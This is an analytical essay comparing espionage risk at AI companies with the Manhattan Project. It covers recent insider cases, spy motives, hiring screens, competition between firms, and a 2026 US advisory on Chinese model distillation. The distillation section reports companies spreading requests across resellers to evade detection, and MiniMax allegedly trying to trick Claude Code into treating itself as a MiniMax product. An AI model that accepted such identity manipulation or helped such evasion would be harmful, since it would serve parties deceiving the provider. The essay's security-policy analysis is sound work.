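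The alleged Saudi connection comes mainly from a memo in which prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail, as described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Prosecutors allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and wanted him to join. In May 2026 the royal allegedly wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He allegedly said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

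He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, when his parental leave was due to start. Investigators found a note headed "Riyadh tasks", which included finding an apartment and a job for his wife. After the arrest his wife and son left without him, on a flight that a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered the Saudi engineer held on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bail, which Tse said seemed like a "blank check".

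Five weeks later Tse changed his mind about detention. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC. On 24 November Tse granted release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. Alfozan was to pay $500,000, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

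Prosecutors asked the court the next day to send him back to jail. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), they allege in their motion that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government. Investigators also allegedly found messages to the Saudi communications ministry and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. If there were dozens of recordings, he had probably been recording for longer than the two days the recorder sat behind the television. His lawyer says he has complied with the terms of his release. The court scheduled a hearing on the motion for 3 December, as KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that day.

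### What if the attacker is a friend?

China, unlike the wartime Soviet Union, is not an American ally, but the OpenAI case is a reason to be careful about lowering the espionage forecast on that basis. The case may turn out to have nothing to do with espionage. But Saudi Arabia is an American partner, and President Trump named it a major non-NATO ally in 2025. If its government directed the recording, a friendly state was using the kind of access that the Soviet Union had in the 1940s, and the likely attackers include American partners as well as rivals.

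The published evidence does not establish that. The messages that ABC News quotes are about hiring Alfozan, and none contains a request for a recording. He could have made recordings for his own purposes, perhaps to make himself more valuable to a future employer. A friendly country can also legally acquire some algorithmic insights by recruiting an engineer, which may reduce its need to spy. The Soviet Union could not openly recruit physicists from Los Alamos.

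American officials were vigilant even though the defendant was a citizen of a partner country. On the day prosecutors unsealed the complaint, the director of the FBI called the protection of American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and the director of national intelligence spoke of foreign threats. Six weeks later, the judge did not see it as a spy case. Such vigilance can catch spies whom a more trusting government would miss, but it also makes arrests and official statements a poor measure of espionage pressure, because they partly reflect how hard the defenders are looking.

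The lack of a comparable alliance today should lower estimates of espionage pressure on AI labs only slightly. Soviet headquarters raised the priority of atomic spying as its leaders grew more interested in the bomb. The alliance made some of that spying easier, but there is little evidence that it was the motive. China has much the same motive to seek AI secrets without an alliance, and several countries friendly to the United States have both a motive and access.

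## Do AI companies face ideological volunteers like Fuchs and Hall?

No AI company employee is publicly known to have passed secrets to a foreign state out of political conviction. Employees have taken secrets for other reasons, and some who share part of Hall's reasoning have spoken out publicly instead. This difference from the Manhattan Project affects how much secret information spies obtain more than it affects espionage pressure, though an intelligence service that cannot count on people like Fuchs and Hall has to work harder for the same secrets.

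### What Fuchs and Hall said about their motives

Klaus Fuchs became a communist as a student in Germany. In the confession he gave MI5 in January 1950, he said his father had taught him to follow his conscience. He had left the Social Democrats for the Communist Party because he thought they had failed to oppose Hitler effectively. As a party activist he came to believe that discipline mattered more than his own ideas of decency. This belief helped him deceive people he liked at Los Alamos. He said he had used Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for spying, and he called the result "a controlled schizophrenia" (quoted in Wellerstein).

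Fuchs also told MI5 that he had lost faith in some of these beliefs and had stopped meeting his Soviet contact early in 1949. At the time, he thought he might keep his job at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, if he confessed. After his release from prison, he told KGB officers in Moscow that bourgeois ideology had led him astray and that he had since corrected himself. Because each account suited its audience, his conduct is better evidence of conviction. He volunteered and went on spying for years. He took some money, but said he accepted it to prove his loyalty.

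Vassiliev's notes record the reasons Ted Hall gave when he made his offer in 1944. Hall called the Soviet Union "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". He argued that since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, the Soviet Union should know about it and follow its progress so that those countries couldn't blackmail it at a peace conference. In the 1990s, after the release of decrypted Soviet cables exposed him, Hall wrote that without his spying the United States might have used the bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s.

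Wellerstein is suspicious of Hall's later claims about the balance of power, which were easier to make in 1997 than in 1944, and thinks ego may have played a large part. The KGB's file is partial evidence against this, because it shows that Hall was already worried about an American monopoly at 19. But it also records his belief that the Soviet Union deserved more trust than any other country, which he would not have needed if he only wanted to prevent a monopoly.

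### Why ideology outweighed money

American law allowed the death penalty for wartime spying, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953. Only a desperate or reckless person would sell secrets at that risk, since an executed spy gets little use from the money. Fuchs could believe that his spying would help other people even if he was caught, and he had already risked his life as a communist in Nazi Germany. The KGB also offered Russell McNutt money to move to Oak Ridge, but he did not move.

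The death penalty is only part of the explanation, because many Americans spied for money during the Cold War despite the risk of very long prison sentences. The Soviet Union of the 1940s also had unusually many educated admirers abroad, and Communist parties gave them a way to make contact. Few American engineers today admire the Chinese government in a similar way.

### How motives changed after 1947

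*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences in those years. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a US defence department centre that studies personnel security. Of the 209, 68 began between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 in 1990 or later. Coders recorded every motive they could find for each person, mostly from public sources. The table gives each motive as a share of all motives recorded.

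| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Recognition or ego | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Money was a motive for 60% of people who began before 1980, 78% of those who began in the 1980s and 55% of those who began later. The fall after 1990 looks sharper as a share of all recorded motives, partly because coders recorded more motives per person, about 2 compared with 1.5 in the earliest group. Divided loyalties, roughly an attachment to another country or its cause, rose from about a quarter of people in the first two periods to 45% in the last. Herbig thinks this rise reflects easier contact with foreign countries and more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. It also reflects her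 decision to count more kinds of offence, such as leaks and export violations.

She has no separate category for ideology. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, who spied for Cuba for three decades out of commitment to its revolution and took no money, appear under divided loyalties. The share who spied for ideology alone is therefore unknown, but it is probably smaller than the share listed under divided loyalties.

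People continued to volunteer as spies after Soviet communism collapsed, however. Volunteers made up 60% of those who began spying in 1990 or later, and they most often started by contacting a foreign embassy. An AI company could therefore face volunteers who are not motivated by ideology.

Herbig's figures are at best a rough guide to AI companies. She counted only American citizens, which would have excluded Fuchs even if he had started spying later. Most of the people in her sample worked for the government or the armed forces, and the sample omits spies who were never caught, whose motives may have been different.

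### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented insider case at a leading AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking cards and software that Google combines into supercomputers for training AI models. The department's description does not mention model weights.

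Around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a Shanghai talent plan, a government scheme to attract skilled people to China. In his application he promised to help China get computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned.

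The authorities arrested the former Google engineer in March 2024. He faced four charges of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). A new indictment in February 2025 charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Unlike theft, economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

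At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone. The jury still convicted him on all 14 counts after only three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

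On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give it trade secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

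On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that he was also ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

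In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus, accusing them of taking part in or supporting the theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists all five. Ding was already appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

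The Ding case is good evidence that an insider could take thousands of pages. It is poor evidence of how hard Chinese intelligence is trying, because no officer seems to have recruited Ding or told him what to take. The Chinese state may still have influenced him without contacting him. A talent plan advertises money and status for people who bring useful skills, which can attract volunteers much as communism did in the 1940s, even if they have no ideological commitment.

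### Which motives could produce a spy at an AI company?

#### Money

Money is the best documented motive for theft, and the penalties for stealing from a company are far lower than they were for stealing from Los Alamos. Ding's sentence was under a year. In 2020 a judge called Anthony Levandowski's theft of self-driving car secrets from Google "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" but sentenced him to only 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him a few months later. But AI researchers are often very well paid, so a bribe has to be large to be worth losing their jobs and shares.

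Neither Ding nor Levandowski sold secrets to a foreign intelligence service, and there is no public case of anyone at an AI company doing so. Herbig describes how it happened outside the AI industry. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese official, met a retired Air Force officer, James Fondren, at their country club. Fondren was trying to start a consulting business, and Kuo became his only client, paying $800 to $1,500 for each paper on Asian affairs. When Fondren returned to a government job and regained his clearance, some of the papers began to include classified information. Kuo told him the papers were going to Taiwan. An AI engineer could gradually start spying in the same way, through paid consulting for a client whose identity is misrepresented.

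#### Nationalism

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch firm in the 1970s and took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges back to Pakistan. He became a central figure in the country's bomb programme, and patriotism was a large part of his motive. His employer resembled an AI company more than Los Alamos did, because it was a civilian firm with light security.

There is no proven case of an ideological volunteer like Fuchs or Hall at an AI company. Ding wrote about helping China, but he was applying for a government award and so had a strong reason to sound patriotic. The appeal to national duty alleged in the OpenAI recording-device case has not been proven.

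#### Pressure on relatives

A state can coerce an employee by threatening their family back home, or by reminding the employee that it knows where the family lives. No public case at an AI company involves coercion. It is also rare in Herbig's data, at 2% of motives since 1980, but she studied American citizens. Foreign employees whose parents live under the government in question are probably more exposed. They also have strong reasons to keep quiet about a threat, so the lack of public cases is only weak reassurance.

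#### Belief in open publication

Many software engineers think that code and research should be free to everyone. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum. Meta had shared them only with approved researchers. Nobody has established who posted them, why, or whether that person worked for Meta. People who believe strongly in open access can also act on that belief legally, by working for a developer that publishes its models.

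#### The wish to balance power

Hall worried about an American monopoly on the atomic bomb. An AI company employee might similarly fear that one company or government will gain overwhelming power from AI, and decide that a rival should have the same technology. No one is publicly known to have given AI secrets to a foreign state for this reason. Hall also thought the Soviet Union deserved trust. An employee who distrusts concentrated power will often distrust the Chinese government too, which leaves few foreign states the employee would want to help.

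### Spies, leakers and whistleblowers

Employees who fear what their company is building can tell the public, and several have. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without retaliation. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document on safety and security planning with three outside researchers for comment. He had also warned OpenAI's board that the company's defences against foreign spies were too weak.

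Like Hall, these people thought that secrecy left too much power with too few people, or put everyone at risk. But Hall gave secrets privately to one government, which could use them without anyone else knowing. A whistleblower usually wants a regulator or the public to act, and often has no need to reveal how a model works. American law also gives some protection to people who report a suspected crime by disclosing trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer.

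Herbig treats leaking as one of five types of espionage, partly because prosecutors have charged leakers such as Chelsea Manning under the same laws as spies. An essay published by the CIA defines leaking and espionage separately and explains that leaking was not a leading threat as recently as 2003. It makes sense to separate the two when estimating espionage pressure on AI companies. A foreign intelligence service may learn more from a published leak, but the leak isn't evidence of how hard the service was trying. If a company counts its whistleblowers as spies, it will overestimate the threat from abroad and may drive worried staff towards less responsible ways of speaking out.

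### How likely is a company to have at least one spy?

Suppose each person a company hires independently has the same small chance, p, of being a spy. The chance that none of its n employees is a spy is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one spy is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of a firm's 5,000 employees has a 0.01% chance of being a spy, the chance that everyone is honest is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one spy. If each employee's chance is 0.1%, the chance that everyone is honest is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%, and the chance of at least one spy is about 99%. The average number of spies rises from 0.5 to 5.

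The Manhattan Project could supply either rate. It employed around 130,000 people at its peak, and historians have identified roughly a dozen spies, which gives about 0.01%. But Los Alamos, its most important laboratory, had at least four among a few thousand staff, or about 0.1%. Using the Los Alamos rate instead of the rate for the whole project raises the answer from 39% to 99%. The count of spies may also be too low. Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes publicly identified the fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

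Even a reliable historical rate would not transfer to an AI company, because it would partly reflect how many young scientists of the 1930s and 1940s admired the Soviet Union. Today's employees have different sympathies, face lower penalties for theft and mostly work without government security clearances. Some of these changes would lower the rate and others would raise it.

The assumption that employees become spies independently is also doubtful. Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law, and other atomic spies had help from their families. If spies always came in pairs, a firm with an average of half a spy would have only about a 22% chance of having any, because the same average number of spies would form fewer groups.

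Whether a company employs a spy also matters less than what that spy can access. McNutt, for instance, had access to far less than Fuchs. If only 200 of the 5,000 employees can access a company's most valuable secrets, a rate of 0.1% gives an 18% chance that at least one of them is a spy. But an intelligence service would concentrate on those 200, so their rate might well be higher than everyone else's.

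### Would screening by nationality help?

Foreign ties can make someone easier to recruit or threaten, but refusing to hire people from rival countries punishes thousands of honest people for what their governments might do. It can also drive talent to the rival. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over accusations that he was a communist. Nobody proved that he was a spy. The government began deportation proceedings but kept him in the country for five years, partly because of what he knew. He left for China in 1955 and became a leader of its missile programme.

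Qian's case is not enough to establish the usual effects of screening. Officials targeted him as an alleged communist, not simply because he was Chinese, and he might eventually have returned to China anyway. But losing him did great harm, and a company that turned away every Chinese researcher would risk a similar loss each time.

The reply is that differences in risk may be real, and a company responsible for dangerous technology cannot ignore them out of politeness. Suppose 1,000 of a firm's 5,000 employees have close ties to a rival state, and that 0.1% of them are spies, compared with 0.01% of their colleagues. The chance that the firm has at least one spy is then about 75%. If it replaced all 1,000 with people at the lower rate, the chance would fall to 39%. In theory that is a substantial gain, but the firm would have turned away 999 honest people for every spy. The gain would also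 shrink if the rival started recruiting people without such ties, as Kuo did with Fondren.

Nobody knows the real rates, so these invented ones make the case for screening look stronger than anyone can show it to be. A better response is to vet everyone who can reach the most valuable secrets, and to consider each person's particular ties and pressures rather than their citizenship. *AI Security Priorities* recommends vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities, though the experts it consulted did not rank this among its ten most important recommendations. Vetting can also give employees a safe way to report threats against their families. They are unlikely to report these threats if they expect to lose their jobs for having foreign relatives.

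A nationality rule would have worked poorly against the Manhattan Project's spies anyway, because Hall and Greenglass were born in New York and Fuchs arrived as a British subject with a British clearance.

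## What changes when the targets are competing firms that sell their product?

The Manhattan Project had one owner and no customers. AI companies compete for staff, money and users, so spies can look for similar secrets at several firms, and a firm that tightens its security risks falling behind its rivals. Selling AI also shows outsiders early on what is worth stealing and lets them copy some of it without breaking in. Such copying may reduce espionage pressure, but the other differences probably increase it or make each attempt more likely to succeed.

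### How the army guarded the bomb

The US Army took charge of the atomic programme in 1942 and protected it much as it protected other secret weapons. It fenced off remote sites, vetted staff, censored their communications and divided the work into compartments so that people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. Shapin's review *Loose Talk* (2021) reports that the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), guesses that perhaps 1% of employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. At the project's peak, that would have been about 1,300 people.

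Compartments also kept scientists from helping one another. Oppenheimer told Groves that technical progress required letting them talk across specialisms, and Groves gave way. The leaders of the research divisions at Los Alamos met regularly to share problems, results and suggestions. This openness may partly explain what Fuchs could pass on. He seems to have known little about producing plutonium, which happened at other sites, but Shapin notes that Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a great deal of information about the bomb's design.

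### Rival investigators and secrets from Congress

The army and the FBI both looked for spies. In March 1943 an FBI microphone in the Oakland home of Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organiser, picked up a scientist describing secret work at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. Apparently nobody had officially told the FBI about the bomb project until then. The two agreed that the army would investigate people who worked on the project, while the FBI kept watching communists and Soviet officials outside it.

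But a spy network usually included people on both sides of that line. For instance, Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, while his courier, Harry Gold, was a chemist in Philadelphia. Early in 1945 the army dismissed Julius Rosenberg from a civilian job inspecting electronic equipment after the FBI supplied evidence that he belonged to the Communist Party. Nobody seems to have connected him with his brother-in-law, David Greenglass, who stayed at Los Alamos until 1946.

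A good deal of the secrecy was aimed at Congress and the public rather than at spies. Wellerstein found that the project's leaders feared, among other things, that politicians who learned its cost might decide the bomb was a waste of money. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated wasteful war spending, asked about the plutonium factory at Hanford in Washington state, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. As the bomb neared completion, Groves counted seven members of Congress who officially knew about it. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, when Soviet intelligence had already been receiving atomic secrets for more than three years.

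Keeping the Manhattan Project secret from Congress did not stop Fuchs or Hall from spying, so how secret the project was is a poor measure of how well it could resist spies. Similarly, an AI company's efforts to hide its product plans from journalists and competitors are a poor measure of its ability to resist espionage.

### Several ways to the same secret

Someone who wants to steal an advanced AI model can choose among several firms. Suppose that three firms have models of similar quality, and that stealing one would cost $10 million at the least secure firm, $40 million at the second and $100 million at the best protected. The attacker would target the least secure firm and pay $10 million. Doubling the defences at the best-protected firm would not change that cost, but raising the least secure firm's defences to the $40 million level would quadruple it.

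An attacker loses little by stealing from the runner-up instead of the leader while their models are close substitutes. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor in the main area of competition. If one firm pulled well ahead, attackers would have more reason to concentrate on it.

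Spies could also get the Manhattan Project's secrets from more than one place. Bertel Broda gave the KGB American reports that had reached his laboratory in Cambridge. But the Americans could limit what they sent to Britain, and did for a time. OpenAI has no such control over security at Google or Meta.

Employees also carry secrets between firms, as Brundage points out. Physicists at Los Alamos had no rival American bomb project to join. California, where many of the AI companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that would stop people from joining a competitor. The law still protects trade secrets after a move, but researchers remember which experiments failed. Once five firms know an algorithmic insight, a spy can get it from whichever of them is most careless.

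Competition makes it hard to estimate the espionage pressure on one firm from the pressure on the whole industry. An intelligence service with a fixed number of officers might spread them over five companies, so that each faces less pressure than a single national project would, or it might assign them all to the weakest company. In the second case, the other four would see few attacks and could wrongly conclude that spies were not targeting the industry.

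### What security costs a firm in a race

Groves also had to balance security against speed, but no American competitor could overtake him or hire his scientists. According to Brundage, if an AI company lets fewer employees reach the model weights, some will find it harder to contribute, and if it divides its research into compartments, fewer people will look at each problem. A measure that slowed research by half, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a nearby competitor, would be untenable. Companies therefore tighten security bit by bit, which he thought would not be enough to keep capable states from stealing very powerful systems.

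He also argues that companies might spend too little on security even by their own reckoning. If a thief copies a model and the public never finds out, users and national security may suffer while the company is unharmed. Groves, by contrast, worked for the government that would have to face a Soviet bomb.

Despite all this, Brundage thinks model weights are worth protecting and that companies can afford to do it together. He regards most algorithmic insights as too easy to remember and repeat, but weights are very large files that few employees need direct access to. A company could therefore let people use a model while making the file very hard to remove. He wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for two things that every company could use. One is confidential computing, hardware that shields data even from whoever controls the rest of the machine. The other is well-documented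 software that lets employees run and adjust a model without being able to take it. He notes that countries with good controls on their nuclear weapons have helped others secure theirs.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks such gradual improvement is too slow. He reasons that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months, and that a commercial firm cannot be expected to hold off a determined state. He compares the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For the riskiest models, he would require government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

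Arnold and Brundage agree that public money should pay for part of this, but they disagree about clearances and how much to keep secret. Brundage says it isn't viable to require clearances for everyone, because so many essential staff are not American citizens. Arnold would apply the strictest rules only to high-risk models, but those are likely to be the newest ones, on which a company most needs its best researchers. The Manhattan Project also supports Arnold's side less than the phrase "military-grade" suggests, because spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb despite the army's fences, vetting and compartmentalization.

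Still, Arnold is probably right that competition alone will not produce enough security. A company that pays for strong protection while its rivals do not may fall behind them, and attackers may still have easier targets among those rivals. A common minimum standard, set by a regulator or by agreement among the firms, would deal with both problems.

### A product that shows its own value

In 1942 Soviet physicists needed stolen papers to learn that a bomb was feasible, and Georgy Flerov had to infer from the lack of fission papers in journals that the Americans had a bomb project. AI companies release their models, publish their test scores and tell investors how much revenue they earn. A rival can buy an account and check the claims, so an intelligence service does not need a spy to find out which company sells the best model for writing software.

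Selling AI products publicly should lead governments to prioritize espionage against the labs earlier than they would for a secret project. Soviet leaders had secret reports on the bomb for nearly four years but only partly believed them until Hiroshima. Governments today can watch AI improve with each release, so they are more likely to raise the priority early and in small steps. Many will also tend to raise it at the same time, because they can all see the same products.

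A government that doubts a company's claims about its latest model can usually try the model within days. Beria suspected that his spies' reports were a trap, but he had no American bomb to test. Public evidence can still mislead, because companies exaggerate and a high test score may be a poor guide to military use.

Unreleased models are the exception. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies unreleased weights as high-value targets, especially for countries that lag behind the United States in computing power. If companies kept their best models to themselves for a long time, foreign governments would again depend on spies to learn what those models could do. Attacker priority might then jump when a secret model came to light, as it did after Hiroshima.

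### How to get the technology without stealing it

A company that falls behind can learn from several sources that the Soviet Union lacked. It can download and study open-weight models and read published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most leading language models, in a public paper in 2017, and DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 model in January 2025. The company can also hire people who have worked for its competitors, as long as they don't bring documents or trade secrets with them.

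Distillation is harder to classify. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use, and may also involve false accounts or getting round a ban on users in certain countries. Breaking the terms is mainly a contract issue, and it is less clear when distillation also counts as trade secret theft.

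### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text, often short words or parts of longer ones) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

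The agencies say the companies spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. Some requests went through resellers whose systems hid users' identities, and others through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and checked the answers they received for signs of tampering by an American company.

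The allegations about individual companies show how much a rival can learn from a product on sale. Moonshot allegedly used American models to improve its own at software engineering and mathematics. Alibaba allegedly took customer service dialogue, image creation and software skills from Claude models and GPT-5. MiniMax allegedly used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in its own development work and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The KGB had to ask Kurchatov's laboratory what to look for, but an AI company can find out by using its competitors' products.

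China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment. China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry had not answered any of the claims about particular companies.

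In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for its Kimi K3 model, experts said that proof of distillation was lacking, and some praised the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). The September advisory added the specific claim that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Three weeks later, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). OpenAI is well placed to see who uses its models, but it also competes with Moonshot.

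The advisory has some weak points. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek first released R1 in January. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, so the agencies may just have the period wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

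The agencies infer that distillation is the "core" of the companies' strategy from its scale and sophistication. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. A small amount of data can still matter a great deal late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or write software. The agencies have stronger grounds for calling DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, since it covers only part of the cost of developing a model.

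For a forecast of espionage pressure, the most important words in the advisory may be "likely with Chinese government awareness", because awareness is much less than direction. If the allegations are true, they show that Chinese companies badly want what American models can do, but not how many intelligence officers China has assigned to get it. The forecast also depends on whether distillation counts as stealing, because adding millions of customer requests to a tally of break-ins would make espionage pressure look enormous.

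### What the Soviets did with a free history of the bomb

The Manhattan Project also made part of its knowledge public. Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described the project's organisation, the physics of chain reactions and the basic methods of producing material for a bomb, but gave only a bare outline of how to assemble the weapon. By the end of 1946 readers had bought more than 103,000 copies, according to Shapin, and Soviet scientists were studying a Russian translation.

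Officials published so much partly because they thought that scientists already knew most of it, would soon work it out, or did not need it to build a bomb. They also wanted a clear line between what former employees could discuss and what they had to keep secret. But the historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), thinks Groves's critics were more right than wrong about the danger. Soviet managers could use the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of new engineers, while Soviet spies filled in some of what it left out.

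Even an omission could be informative. The first edition mentioned that some products of fission can "poison" a reactor by absorbing neutrons and slowing the reaction. The publisher's edition dropped the sentence, but the Russian translation included it, so someone in Moscow had probably compared the two editions.

One government decided what went into the Smyth Report, but each AI company decides for itself what to publish, so one company's paper may supply a detail that another has carefully left out. AI companies also publish continually, so a rival can learn the outline of their work without waiting for a report at the end of a war.

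### Do substitutes reduce the demand for theft?

Selling access to AI models arguably reduces the pressure to steal them. Stealing weights is expensive, risky and illegal, whereas subscriptions are cheap and open-weight models are free. A company that can get most of what it wants by distillation has little reason to ask its government to steal a competitor's weights. The Soviet Union could not buy an American bomb, so it had to rely on scientists and spies to learn how to build one.

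However, substitutes can also make stolen secrets more useful. A team that has studied open-weight models and read the published research can make better use of a stolen training method, much as the Smyth Report helped Soviet engineers use secret papers. The Soviet Union also still wanted secrets after the report came out. In autumn 1945, the KGB was planning a larger scientific network, though Hiroshima was a major reason for that.

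A company that distils a competitor's model may still want more than the model's answers. Those answers do not reveal how the competitor trained the model, and nobody can distil a model without access to it. Brundage expects that attackers will sometimes still want the weights themselves. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that China could "never get ahead" by distilling American models, but "never" is too strong, since a company can combine distillation with good ideas of its own.

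A rival gains less from stealing a model if it can make a good imitation by distillation. Suppose a stolen copy is worth 100 to the rival and a distilled imitation is worth 80. Stealing the model adds only 20. If the American company makes distillation harder, so that the imitation is worth only 40, stealing adds 60. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend detecting suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. These measures may be sensible, but if they work, they will also give rivals a stronger reason to break in. A company should therefore improve the security of its weights before it makes distillation harder, or at the same time.

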